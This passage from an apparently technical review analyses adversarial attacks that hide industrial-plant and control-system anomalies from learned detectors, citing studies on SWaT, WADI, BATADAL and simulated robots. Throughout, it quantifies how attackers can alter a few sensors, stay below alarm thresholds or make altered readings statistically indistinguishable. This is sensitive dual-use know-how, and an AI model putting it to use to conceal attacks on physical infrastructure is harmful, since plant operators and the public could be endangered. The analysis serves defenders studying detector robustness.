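Neural networks can have an L much larger than 1, which shortens the guaranteed distance. L would be 1 if the network always returned the point closest to its input among all its possible outputs. The error would then be the distance from the input to a fixed set of points, and that distance can't change by more than the input moves. In *Robustness of Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Under Adversarial Impact*, Goodge, Hooi and colleagues (2020) designed a defence that approximates such a network.

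*Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee without calculating L. The method adds random noise to many copies of the input and uses the median of their scores, which limits how fast the final score can change. It measures perturbations by dynamic time warping, a distance that first aligns two series in time, so a slightly delayed signal counts as nearly unchanged.

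One of their models, TimesNet, can detect anomalies from reconstruction error. Its average guaranteed distance, within which a change cannot alter the decision, ranged from 0.011 to 0.120 across eight datasets. The distance adds up changes over a window of 50 time steps, so altering a single reading by 0.12 could reach even the largest of these averages. On one dataset, only 11% of samples had any guarantee. The guaranteed distances are lower limits, so larger changes may also leave the decision unchanged.

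### What it takes to hide an anomaly

For concealment, the same sensitivity L gives the minimum length of the change:

‖δ‖ ≥ (‖r‖ − √τ) / L

Suppose one of the 100 sensors is off by 20 noise units. About nine-tenths of the squared offset lies outside the retained components, so the squared error averages 90 + 0.9 × 20² = 450. To hide the offset, an attacker must change the readings by a vector of length at least √450 − √130, or about 9.8. An attacker who can change each reading by at most 0.3 can only reduce the squared error to about 395.

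An attacker can offset one sensor by less than about 6.7 without any concealment and keep the mean error below 130, because the score sums the errors of all the sensors. With changes of up to 0.3 on every sensor, the attacker can hide an offset of just under 10. Most of this increase comes from cancelling ordinary noise on the other 99 sensors, which leaves their residuals unusually small.

A detector that measures where the error is concentrated might detect this even if the total error is normal. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports near-perfect detection with this kind of check, but on network traffic rather than sensor readings.

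The shortest change that hides the 20-unit offset also reduces the false reading from 20 units to about 12. To keep the full 20, the attacker would have to change each of the other 99 sensors by about six noise units so that the whole pattern fits the ten components. In a plant where only a few sensors depend on one another, far fewer would have to change. With the two tank gauges, the attacker would need to alter only the second one.

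In 2020, Goodge and colleagues tested whether recorded attacks from SWaT and WADI could be hidden from autoencoders. They altered the attack readings to lower the reconstruction error, either with random changes that they kept when the error fell or with repeated gradient-sign steps. Both methods made the attacks harder to detect, and the gradient-sign steps had the larger effect.

### Four sensors out of 82

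Erba and colleagues limited the number of sensors that an attacker could alter. They defined concealment as the problem of minimising the detector's mean squared error,

(1/n) Σ(x̂ᵢ − (xᵢ + δᵢ))²

where x̂ᵢ is the reconstruction of the altered reading. At most k of the n sensors may change, and the detector must classify the result as safe. In their white-box search, each altered reading also had to stay within that sensor's normal operating range.

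The experiments used 82 sensors from WADI and 43 variables from a new simulation of the BATADAL attacks, which left out the concealment present in the original data. They altered only readings recorded during attacks, so the results measure concealment separately from false alarms. The table shows the autoencoder's recall on WADI.

| Sensors altered, of 82 | Attacker knows the detector | Attacker doesn't know the detector | Replay of earlier normal data |
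|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| 30 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 82 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

An attacker with full knowledge of the detector cut its recall from 0.68 to 0.12 by altering four sensors. Altering more sensors lowered recall only slightly further. The detector's score averages the squared residuals over all 82 sensors, so a few badly reconstructed sensors probably caused most of the error above the threshold.

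Erba and colleagues chose the four sensors separately for each attack. They first ran the search without a limit, then took the sensors it had changed most often. They describe this as a best case for the attacker. In a more realistic test, the attacker could alter only the sensors connected to one controller, and recall on WADI again fell to 0.12. The effect was much smaller on BATADAL, where altering the best four of 43 variables reduced recall from 0.60 to 0.35.

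Replay hid attacks well only when it covered almost every sensor. Replaying 30 sensors on WADI raised detection recall to 0.89, well above its level without concealment, and replaying 25 variables on BATADAL raised it to 0.94. As in the replay test by Zizzo and colleagues, the old readings contradicted the current ones from the unaltered channels.

An attacker who didn't know the detector could still lower its recall with a second autoencoder, trained on normal data to turn anomalous readings into ordinary ones. When this second autoencoder altered all 43 BATADAL variables, recall fell from 0.60 to 0.14 for the autoencoder detector, from 0.63 to 0.12 for an LSTM detector and from 0.67 to 0.18 for a convolutional one. This suggests that the weakness isn't specific to one type of network.

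Erba and colleagues also ran a test on the physical WADI plant. The detector caught four of five process manipulations when it received the true readings, and none when either kind of attacker altered them. In this test the attacker could alter every sensor. The detector raised two ten-minute false alarms during seven hours of normal operation.

These experiments limit how many readings change, but each altered reading can take any value in its normal range. They therefore show that an attacker who controls a few data streams can hide an attack, but give little evidence about an attacker who can change each sensor's reading only slightly. *Security Aspects of Anomaly Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Erba, 2023) later studied the smallest perturbations that conceal an anomaly, mainly on other types of detector.

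### When the false reading has to cause the damage

Kravchik and Shabtai reached a much more reassuring conclusion. They took 18 SWaT attacks in which a false sensor reading causes the damage and used a gradient-based search to hide them from detectors they had trained. The attacker knew everything about the model. The search optimised the whole series together, so each reading received the same change in every window that contained it.

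In one attack, a tank's level sensor reports too high a level, so the controller drains the tank too far. A convolutional network that monitored only this sensor was easy to evade. A search found altered readings that stayed high enough to cause the damage but were close to the network's predictions.

When Kravchik and Shabtai added one more signal to the model, the search could lower the error only by bringing the reported level back towards normal, and such a reading would no longer cause the tank to drain. They saw the same behaviour in autoencoder-based models. For some other attacks, the search failed even when the model monitored a single sensor. When they limited each change to 0.05 on data scaled from 0 to 1, every attempt failed.

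The two papers assume different attackers and use different alarm rules:

| | Erba and colleagues | Kravchik and Shabtai |
|---|---|---|
| Destination of the altered readings | Monitoring system only | Controller and detector |
| Cause of the physical damage | A separate manipulation of the process | The altered readings |
| Limit on the changes | Number of sensors | None at first, then 0.05 per reading |
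| Alarm rule | Squared error averaged over all sensors | Largest residual on any sensor, if it persists |

This difference in attackers explains most of the disagreement. Suppose an attacker forces a valve open to make a tank overflow. Reporting a normal level to the monitoring system hides the attack, and the tank still overflows. If the attacker instead relies on a falsely low level reading to keep the controller filling the tank, correcting that reading stops the attack. Lowering the reconstruction error moves the readings towards the detector's expected values, but this hinders only an attacker who needs the controller to act on false readings.

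Kravchik and Shabtai consider their attacker more realistic, because someone who tampers with a remote sensor often has no access to the protected network behind it. Erba and colleagues argue that an attacker could take over a single substation and falsify what it reports. Both are possible, and the public datasets include both. Many SWaT attacks feed false values to the controllers, while some BATADAL attacks also falsify what the monitoring system receives.

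The choice of alarm rule probably matters too. In the 100-sensor example, a single sensor can be off by 6.7 noise units before the mean error reaches the threshold. A rule based on the largest residual would usually detect an offset of that size, which makes it harder for an attacker to hide a large error on one sensor.

Kravchik and Shabtai's evidence doesn't show that evasion always destroys an attack's physical effect. They worked only with recorded data, so they couldn't run the plant with the altered readings, and they acknowledge that attacks outside the dataset might behave differently. Their search lowers the residual and keeps the readings valid, but it doesn't appear to require the physical effect to survive. A search with that requirement might find solutions that theirs missed.

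In 2018, Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos altered sensor readings so that a reactor reached a dangerous pressure while both a linear model and a neural network classified the readings as normal. The example shows that a false reading can evade a learned detector and still cause harm, although neither detector was an autoencoder. An autoencoder should be easiest to evade when the harmful change lies mostly in directions that the network reproduces.

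A direct comparison would need a simulator that calculates how the plant responds to false readings, such as the one used for BATADAL. Both attackers would face the same detector with the same false-positive budget, and each would minimise the reconstruction error while keeping the physical damage above a fixed level. If the attacker whose readings also reach the controller failed even when controlling many sensors, Kravchik and Shabtai's confidence would be justified. If that attacker succeeded by altering related sensors together, the protection Kravchik and Shabtai found would depend on the attacker controlling only a few sensors.

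## Close in value and close in distribution

The attackers in the autoencoder experiments faced limits on how far they could move each reading or how many sensors they could change. Researchers often call a perturbation within a small limit "indistinguishable" from genuine data. This can mean that each altered reading is close to the genuine reading it replaces, or that the altered readings as a whole follow the same distribution as genuine ones. A detector on a plant receives only the altered readings, not the genuine ones they replace, so what it can detect depends on how the distribution of the altered readings differs from that of genuine data.

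### Either can hold without the other

Suppose a level sensor reports whole millimetres and an attacker adds 0.2 mm to every reading. Each reading changes only slightly, but the sensor never produces a value such as 612.2 mm, so a single reading is enough to detect the attack.

Now suppose another sensor's readings follow a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 10. The attacker replaces each reading x with 100 − x, so 35 becomes 65. Each reading changes by about 16 units on average, but the altered readings have exactly the same distribution as the genuine ones. No test on this sensor alone can detect the change, however many samples it uses.

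A second sensor could expose the perturbation. In the autoencoder example, altering only one of the two tank gauges would make their readings move in opposite directions. "Distribution" has to mean the joint distribution of everything the detector receives, across sensors and over time, because a perturbation can pass a test on a narrower distribution and still be easy to detect.

### What the KL divergence allows

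A standard bound connects the KL divergence to a detector's error rates. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, use it to define how detectable an attack is. Let α be the probability of a false alarm and β the probability of a missed detection. For any detector,

α log(α/(1 − β)) + (1 − α) log((1 − α)/β) ≤ D(f₀‖f₁)

The left side is the KL divergence between two distributions of the detector's output, which is an alarm with probability α on normal data and with probability 1 − β on altered data. The bound holds because the detector computes its alarm from the data, and no computation can make two distributions easier to tell apart.

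If D is zero, α must equal 1 − β, so the detector alarms as often on altered data as on normal data. For example, a detector that never alarms has α = 0 and β = 1. Franzmeyer and colleagues write that both error rates are one half when D is zero, but this is only one possibility.

The table applies the bound at a false positive rate of 1%. The last column gives the recall of the best possible test when the change is a shift in the mean of Gaussian noise.

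| KL divergence D | Highest recall the bound permits | Best test for a Gaussian shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 65% | 18% |
| 4.5 | 99% | 75% |

The last row is the earlier example with changes of 0.3 on each of 100 sensors. The bound is an upper limit, and even the best test can perform well below it. As with CUSUM, even a very small D per sample becomes detectable over enough independent samples.

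The size of the perturbation doesn't appear in the bound. D is infinite for the 0.2 mm change and zero for the mirrored readings.

### Comparing two sets of readings

The KL divergence is hard to estimate when there are many sensors. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is easier to calculate because it compares two sets of samples directly. It needs a kernel, a function that measures how similar two readings are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

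k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical readings and close to 0 for readings much further apart than the width σ. For one set of readings x and another set y,

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

The first two terms measure similarity within each set and the third measures similarity between them. If both sets come from the same distribution, the terms cancel except for sampling noise. For two Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and a kernel of width 1, MMD² is 0.18 when the means differ by 1 and 0.017 when they differ by 0.3.

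A permutation test checks whether the measured MMD is larger than chance would produce. It pools the two sets, shuffles them into two new sets many times, and recalculates the MMD each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an MMD at least as large as the original, so a small p-value means the sets differ.

With a Gaussian kernel of width σ, if no reading moves by more than ‖δ‖, the MMD between the original and altered sets is at most ‖δ‖/σ. For the 0.2 mm change and a kernel width of 10 mm, this bound is 0.02, even though the KL divergence is infinite. The MMD test might therefore need a lot of data to detect a change that a check for whole numbers would catch at once. It also ignores the order of the samples, so it can't detect an implausible sequence of plausible readings unless the analyst includes the changes between consecutive readings.

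### A battery controller that passed one test and failed another

Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024), in *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used the MMD to test perturbations against a neural network that controls a home battery. The home is simulated using real measurements from California. Every hour the network receives 31 values, including outdoor temperature, sunlight, electricity price and battery charge, and sets how much to charge or discharge the battery. The attacker knows the network and can alter these values, most of which run from 0 to 1.

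With a controller that chooses among 20 charging levels and no attack, the building used 0.88 times as much electricity as it did without a controller. When the attacker only tried to change the controller's decisions, it succeeded for about 99% of observations, but consumption rose only to 0.91 or 0.93 because most of the new decisions were nearly as good as the old ones. When the attacker aimed for the worst decision at every step, consumption reached 3.27, but temperature readings were off by several degrees every hour.

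Broda-Milian and colleagues therefore posed a problem between these two, in which the attacker pushes the controller as far as possible towards the opposite decision, such as charging instead of discharging, within a fixed budget. With ε = 0.05, this attack reversed 95.7% of the decisions of a controller that could choose any charging rate, and raised its consumption to 1.24.

They then reduced the budget until the altered values looked plausible. The final budget was 0.03 for most values, 0.00048 for net electricity consumption, and zero for solar generation, the time and the date. Consumption under the continuous controller still rose by nearly 10%. The controller with 20 levels was much more robust, and the only attack on it that passed the MMD test raised consumption by 3%.

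Before testing the altered observations, the researchers needed to know how much normal data differ from each other. Winter and summer are so different that the test found significant differences in many comparisons of clean data, including one between even and odd hours. The researchers eventually split the 24 hours of each day at random into two halves and repeated this to obtain 100 pairs of clean sets. The altered observations differed less from the originals than the two sets in any clean pair differed from each other, and the p-value was high.

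This low MMD mostly reflects closeness in value, because the altered set is a slightly changed copy of the set used for comparison. The means of two separate samples of 1,000 independent readings with standard deviation 1 typically differ by about 0.045. If an attacker adds 0.03 to every reading in one sample, its mean shifts by 0.03, which is less than the typical gap between two clean samples. Broda-Milian and colleagues call the comparison with the originals the best case for detection, but the MMD test doesn't use the pairing between each altered observation and its original. A defender who had the originals could subtract them from the altered readings.

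The result changed when they applied the test to the absolute change in each value from one hour to the next. The MMD was 0.0035 with a p-value of 0%, so the changes between altered observations had a clearly different distribution. The change in an altered reading is

x(t) − x(t − 1) + δ(t) − δ(t − 1)

and the last two terms can add up to 2ε, or 0.06. Suppose a value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 over the year but typically changes by only 0.02 in an hour. Perturbations of ±0.03 with random signs increase the standard deviation of the value by about 0.5%. They increase the standard deviation of its hourly change from 0.02 to 0.047.

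Broda-Milian and colleagues still consider it difficult to pick out individual altered observations. Of the hourly changes, 97.6% stayed within the range of the original data, but 15.3% of observations had more than one value outside it. The second figure seems more useful to a defender than they suggest. If the range covers the whole clean year, an alarm triggered by at least two values outside it at once would flag an altered observation about every seven hours. It is unknown how often the alarm would also flag unusual weather in a new year.

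A real defender could compare the data only with historical data, and both weather and consumption habits change. An attacker could also penalise abrupt changes in the perturbation, as Ghosh and colleagues do in their version of the optimisation problem. The MMD result on hourly changes therefore applies to attacks that treat each observation separately.

An attacker who had only the controller's past observations and decisions needed a larger budget to cancel the controller's benefit, an ε of about 0.06 for the continuous controller and 0.13 for the one with 20 levels. Broda-Milian and colleagues found that budgets above 0.03 were statistically detectable.

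### Limiting the divergence instead of the size

An illusory attack limits detectability directly. The attacker solves

minimise the controller's expected reward such that D(ρ₀‖ρ₁) ≤ κ

Here ρ₀ is the distribution of whole sequences of observations and actions in normal operation, ρ₁ is their distribution under attack, and κ is the permitted divergence. Because the limit applies to whole sequences, it also restricts the hour-to-hour changes that exposed the battery attack. Franzmeyer and colleagues call an attack perfect if κ is zero.

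They illustrate the idea with a system that starts in one of two states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The controller observes the state and chooses one of two actions, and its reward depends on the state and the action. An attacker can report the wrong state.

| Attack | Report in the rarer state | Report in the commoner state | How often the controller sees the rarer state | Expected return |
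|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | True | True | 1/3 | 1 |
| Unrestricted | False | False | 2/3 | 0 |
| Perfect illusory | False | False half the time | 1/3 | 1/6 |

The unrestricted attack always causes the wrong action, but the controller sees the rarer state twice as often as it should. The KL divergence is (1/3) log 2, or about 0.23 per run, so a few dozen runs would usually reveal the attack.

The perfect attack preserves the frequency of each observation. In the more common state it gives a false report half the time, which produces the rarer observation in 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 of all runs. The controller acts correctly only when the attacker reports the more common state truthfully, also in 1/3 of runs. If a wrong action earns nothing, the returns in the table imply a reward of 1/2 for the right action in the more common state and 2 in the rarer one. The controller's expected return is then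 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, a small amount that the attacker has to allow to stay undetectable.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested attacks on four simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The detector applied CUSUM to anomaly scores from a learned model of normal behaviour and was tuned to raise a false alarm in 3% of normal runs. The table compares illusory attacks with attacks that had the same size limit but no limit on divergence. Lower rewards mean the attack did more damage.

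| Task | Normal reward | Reward, size limit only | Runs detected | Reward, illusory attack | Runs detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 9 | 100% | 11 | 3.7% |
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 | 100% | −980 | 3.6% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 | 100% | −241 | 0% |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 | 96% | −261 | 1.6% |

The illusory attacks did somewhat less damage but largely escaped detection. But the 0% for HalfCheetah shows that the match was imperfect, because about 3% of the attacked runs would have raised an alarm if they had followed the normal distribution, as in normal runs. The practical version of the attack penalises the gap between each reported observation and the one the system's normal dynamics would produce from the previous report. This probably makes the reports too predictable. The detector flags only high anomaly scores, so it misses this, much as the CUSUM in the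 BATADAL test missed a constant pressure reading. A detector that also checked for abnormally low scores might do better.

The perfect attacks substitute readings from an invented run that starts from the mirror image of the true starting state and then follows the system's normal dynamics. These readings can be far from the true values, as with the readings of 100 − x. The attacks raised alarms in 2.9% to 3.1% of runs, as the theory predicts. The reward fell from 500 to 30 in CartPole but only from 958 to 679 in Hopper.

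Ten students also watched short videos of two of the tasks. They judged 34% of the normal clips suspicious, compared with 32% of the clips under illusory attack and more than 80% of those under the other attacks. The study was too small to rule out a modest difference between the rates for normal clips and clips under illusory attack.

To carry out an illusory attack, the attacker must know how the system behaves and control all the observations. Training took 10 to 20 hours, compared with 6 to 12 for a learned attack limited only by the size of the perturbation. Franzmeyer and colleagues also assume that the controller can't observe its reward during the attack. In a plant, readings from one unaltered flow meter or an independent record of energy use could contradict the fabricated observations.

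### Detecting and repairing altered observations

A learned controller has to act even when its observations look wrong. In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) leave the controller unchanged and place two autoencoders in front of it. The first is trained on normal sequences and raises an alarm when the largest residual exceeds a threshold. The second learns to turn altered observations back into the originals, and its output replaces the observation only when the first raises an alarm.

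Training the second autoencoder requires pairs of original and altered observations. Xiong and colleagues create these by altering recorded normal data, so no robot has to run under attack. They tested the defence on five simulated robots with two controllers each, against four kinds of attack, and it raised the reward in all 40 cases. For one controller of the HalfCheetah robot, the strongest attack cut the reward to 1,017. The defence restored it to 8,174, close to the 8,935 that the defended controller earned without an attack. Recovery was weakest for one controller of the Ant robot, which earned 1,042 under attack with the defence, compared with 5,538 without an attack.

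The detector classified at least 95% of normal observations correctly. A false positive rate of up to 5% would be intolerable in a control room, but here a false alarm only replaces a good observation with a slightly less accurate one. The defended controllers kept 91% to 100% of their normal reward.

The main alternative, ATLA, trains the controller itself together with an attacker. Xiong and colleagues' defended controllers performed better than ATLA controllers in normal operation and about equally well under attack. Broda-Milian and colleagues found a similar drawback on the home battery, where ATLA reduced the damage from attacks but made the controller use more electricity the rest of the time.

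The hardest test for a defence is an attacker who knows about it. Xiong and colleagues let the attacker target the controller and both autoencoders together. This reduced the reward by up to a further 28%, but in 23 of the 40 cases the reward rose, by as much as 63%. An attacker who knows more can always reuse the earlier perturbation, so the true worst-case reward can't be higher than before. The search therefore often failed to find the strongest attack, and 28% is probably too low an estimate of the largest further loss.

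The defence also depends on the first autoencoder raising an alarm. If an attack produced a plausible sequence from start to finish, as a perfect illusory attack does, the autoencoder would have no anomaly to detect.

### Classifiers trained on altered readings

If altered readings follow a different distribution, a classifier may be able to learn the difference from examples. Jia and colleagues tried this in 2021 with the perturbations that had defeated their CUSUM detector. They trained a small neural network and a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to separate original from altered data. Half of the data were altered, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50. The table shows the accuracy on SWaT of the neural network first and the random forest second.

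| Trained on | Tested on sensors, 1% | Sensors, 10% | All channels, 1% | All channels, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors, 1% | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.78 / 0.99 | 0.96 / 0.99 |
| Sensors, 10% | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.54 / 0.50 | 0.64 / 0.99 |
| All channels, 1% | 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.50 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| All channels, 10% | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.94 | 1.00 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

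In the table, both classifiers detected 1% sensor noise with an accuracy of 0.99 after training on it, and the random forest kept that accuracy in all four settings. On WADI, both classifiers scored 1.00 in every setting after the same training. Jia and colleagues conclude that their attacks are generally difficult to detect unless they involve a lot of noise, but these results don't support that as a statement about the data.

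The failures on SWaT came mostly from training on the wrong examples. A classifier trained only on 10% noise can place its boundary anywhere between clean data and 10% noise, so it may treat 1% noise as clean. One trained on 1% noise has to place the boundary much closer to the clean data, so it also detects larger noise. Classifiers trained on altered actuators could rely on impossible pump and valve states, which are absent when only the sensors change. In most cases where accuracy was 0.50, the F1 score was zero, so the classifier had detected none of the altered data.

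Low noise was therefore hard to detect only for some classifiers trained on other kinds of noise. But on WADI, both classifiers detected 1% sensor noise with an accuracy of 0.99 after training on 10% noise.

A gradient-sign step moves nearly every sensor by exactly the same fraction of its range, so it may leave traces like the 0.2 mm in the first example. The change would show immediately in a sensor that normally stays at a constant value. This could explain why a classifier can detect a 1% change so reliably while the CUSUM detector, which was built without altered data, performed little better than chance. An accuracy of 0.99 could still mean about one false alarm every 100 seconds. More importantly, Jia and colleagues computed the perturbations against the predictor and didn't test an attacker who also tried to fool the classifiers.

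### Ten detectors that attackers learned to avoid

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods for detecting altered images and bypassed all of them. Their search minimises the size of the perturbation plus a penalty for failing to fool the classifier. To evade a detector as well, they either added a penalty for being detected or treated the classifier and detector as a single model.

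Two of the methods trained a network on altered images, much as Jia and colleagues did with sensor data. On handwritten digits, these networks detected at least 98% of altered images when the attacker did not take the networks into account. An attacker who did so succeeded every time, with perturbations only 10% to 13% larger.

Another detector used PCA to find altered digits, which had unusually large values in the last principal components. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the borders of the images, where pixels are almost always exactly zero in genuine digits. The difference disappeared on colour photographs, and an attacker could avoid it even on digits by leaving the border unchanged. If Jia and colleagues' classifiers relied on similar traces in constant sensors, an attacker could avoid those too.

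The MMD test also failed. It had worked against simple gradient-sign perturbations, but when Carlini and Wagner used the smallest perturbations they could find, it found no significant difference with either 100 digits or 10,000 photographs. For this reason, Broda-Milian and colleagues treat the test as a check for trivially detectable attacks. Passing it doesn't prove that two distributions are the same.

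The result also depends on where one measures similarity. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) applies the kernel to a trained image classifier's internal values instead of to raw pixels. Altered and natural images differed most in one of the network's last layers, and an MMD computed there could separate them. This fits the example with 100 sensors, where the sum of squares barely changed but the model's output shifted by 3 standard deviations. The perturbation has to move the model's internal values to work, so a test on those values has a stronger signal.

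The most robust of the ten methods ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and measured how much its answers varied. It still caught 60% of the altered images from Carlini and Wagner's first search. After they changed the function that the search minimised, 98% of the attacks succeeded. The photographs needed perturbations about five times larger than before, though still too small to see. A better search made the attack more successful, which is a good reason to distrust the mild losses in Xiong and colleagues' test.

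### What a robust detector would imply

Such failures could mean that researchers hadn't yet found the right detector. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a robust detector would also solve robust classification, which many had considered harder. Here, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust on an example at distance ε if it classifies the original correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within ε.

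Tramèr uses such a detector to construct a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2. If the detector accepts an input, the classifier uses its label. If the detector rejects the input, the classifier searches within ε/2 for any input that the detector accepts and uses that input's label.

The proof adds two distances. The altered input is at most ε/2 from the original, and the accepted input is at most ε/2 from the altered one, so the accepted input is within ε of the original. The detector must therefore label it correctly. The search always finds an accepted input because the detector accepts the original. The new classifier's error rates, on both clean and altered inputs, are no higher than the detector's.

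A similar argument works in the other direction. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 gives a detector that is robust at ε, although the detector's error rate on clean inputs may be as high as the classifier's on altered ones. Neither construction needs more training data, but both require a search that is usually impractical for a neural network.

Tramèr used the result to check the claims of 14 published detectors. One paper claimed 75% accuracy against changes of length 2.9 in small colour photographs. That would imply a slow classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of length 1.45, when the best known classifier reached 30%. For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claims implied a classifier far better than any then known. Tramèr thinks the most likely reason is weak testing, since most of the papers tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector.

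The theorem doesn't prove that detection is impossible, and it doesn't directly cover the anomaly detectors used in plants. Those detectors have no labels to recover, whereas Tramèr's detector may accept an altered input as long as its label stays correct. The theorem applies most closely to a controller with a fixed set of actions and an alarm, such as the battery controller with 20 charging levels, if each observation has one correct action. If no perturbation up to 0.06 could make that controller take a wrong action without an alarm, then some slow controller with no alarm could choose correctly under any perturbation up to 0.03.

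## False-alarm budgets and what passes beneath them

Unlike the simulated robots that Xiong and colleagues defended, a control room cannot tolerate frequent false alarms, because somebody has to investigate each one. This limits how low an operator can set the threshold, and an attacker who knows the threshold can plan an attack that stays below it.

### From a false-positive rate to alarms per day

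The number of false alarms depends on how often the detector makes a decision. Blakely resamples plant data to one reading every 30 seconds, which gives 2,880 decisions a day. A false positive rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day, and 1% means about 29. SWaT and WADI record data every second, and a detector that makes a decision that often would raise 30 times as many false alarms at the same false positive rates.

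| Time between decisions | False alarms a day at 0.1% | At 1% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 3 | 29 | 144 |
| 1 second | 86 | 864 | 4,320 |

About three false alarms a day add up to roughly 1,050 a year. If the plant suffered one attack a year and the detector caught it, about one alarm in a thousand would be real. At a false positive rate of 1%, about one in ten thousand would be real. Lowering the threshold to catch smaller changes therefore makes each alarm less informative, and an operator who has investigated hundreds of false alarms will probably take the next one less seriously.

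The conversion is only approximate. Some detectors score a window of readings at a time. Blakely's LSTM produces about one score for every 20 readings, so with a false-alarm budget of 0.1% it would raise a false alarm about once a week. False alarms from several detectors add up, so four detectors with a 0.1% budget each could produce up to 12 a day. A threshold set on past data may also produce far more false alarms later, as Shi and colleagues found on SWaT.

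### The same disturbances on a simulator and a plant

Blakely compared 11 detectors at the 0.1% budget on the simulated Tennessee Eastman process and on a real liquid-sodium test loop with 143 channels. The classical detectors were PCA reconstruction, Hotelling's T² (a distance from the normal mean that allows for correlations), an isolation forest and a change-point score. The neural detectors were an autoencoder and an LSTM predictor. The other five looked for broken dependencies or causal links between channels.

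Blakely added disturbances to data from normal operation, such as a drifting sensor or small setpoint changes that resemble an operator's. Each disturbance comes in four tiers of severity. Tier 1 stays within a channel's usual operating range, tier 2 spreads across its permitted range, tier 3 concentrates near the permitted limits, and tier 4 may exceed them. Blakely reports mainly on tier 2 because its values don't trigger a simple alarm on high and low values.

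Tier 2 changes are large by the standards of the earlier experiments. Their magnitudes typically vary by about a sixth of the channel's permitted range, whereas the noise that disrupted Jia and colleagues' CUSUM detector was 1% of each sensor's scaled range. The table gives the share of altered readings that the best detector of each kind flagged, for the seven disturbances Blakely could apply to both processes.

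| Disturbance, tier 2 | Classical, simulator | Classical, plant | Neural, simulator | Neural, plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating flow | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Imitated operator changes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Unstable control loop | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Related channels moved together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Growing sensor noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
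| Drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Replay of earlier readings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The neural detectors flagged at least 90% of altered readings for two disturbances on the simulator, but never more than 12% on the plant. The best classical detector did equally well on both processes except against an oscillating flow, where its recall fell from 1.00 to 0.06. The simulator lacks the equipment for two further disturbances. On the plant, the best classical detector flagged all the readings these altered, while the best neural detector flagged 12% for one and 10% for the other.

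Even a recall of 0.10 can be useful. With 120 readings an hour, a detector that scored each one would raise about 12 alarms during an hour-long disturbance, compared with one false alarm about every eight hours in normal operation. An operator would probably notice that. At a recall of 0.01, the detector would raise about one alarm in that hour, which would be easy to dismiss.

The comparison favours the classical family, because its result is the best of four detectors and the neural result is the best of two. An operator would not know in advance which of the four to trust, and running them all would increase the number of false alarms. Blakely also used the same settings everywhere and never tuned the neural networks. For example, the autoencoder compresses its input to four values for both the plant, which has 143 channels, and the simulator, which has 53. The experiment is therefore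 good evidence against taking an untuned network from a simulator to a plant, but weaker evidence against neural detectors in general.

The comparison also can't show whether simulation itself causes the difference, because the two processes differ in many other ways. Both ran almost entirely at steady state, and Blakely expects neural detectors to have the advantage in plants that often start up, shut down or change products. Detectors that did well on the simulator tended to do well on the plant too, but about 22% of pairs of detectors switched order at the 0.1% false-alarm budget.

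### What a detector leaves out of its score

A detector can miss a large change at any threshold if the change doesn't affect its score. Blakely's change-point detector did no better than chance against constant offsets (an AUC of 0.500). Its score combines the difference between consecutive readings (weighted 0.5), the change in that difference (0.3) and the variance over a recent window (0.2). Readings of 50.1, 49.9 and 50.2 have differences of −0.2 and 0.3, and adding 5 to all three readings changes neither the differences nor the variance.

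A frozen sensor reduces all three parts of the score to zero, which is why the score's AUC is about 0.44, below chance. Detectors that compare levels did much better on frozen sensors, with an AUC of 1.000 for PCA reconstruction, 0.992 for Hotelling's T² and 0.965 for the autoencoder. Despite the autoencoder's high AUC, even the better of the two neural detectors flagged only 10% of the readings from frozen sensors at tier 2 and the 0.1% false-alarm budget.

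Blakely did not test CUSUM, and the change-point score is a different method. A CUSUM on the residual would accumulate a constant offset larger than its slack, as long as the expected value did not move with the altered readings. The change-point detector separated four other disturbances perfectly.

Every family of detectors missed almost all of the replay on both processes. Old readings look normal unless they contradict current ones, as they did when Erba and colleagues replayed only some of WADI's sensors. In Blakely's data the plant was running steadily, so an earlier hour probably looked much like the present one. The replay also hid nothing, because the readings it replaced were normal. The result shows that these detectors don't recognise stale data, but it doesn't show that they would miss a replay that covered up an overflowing tank.

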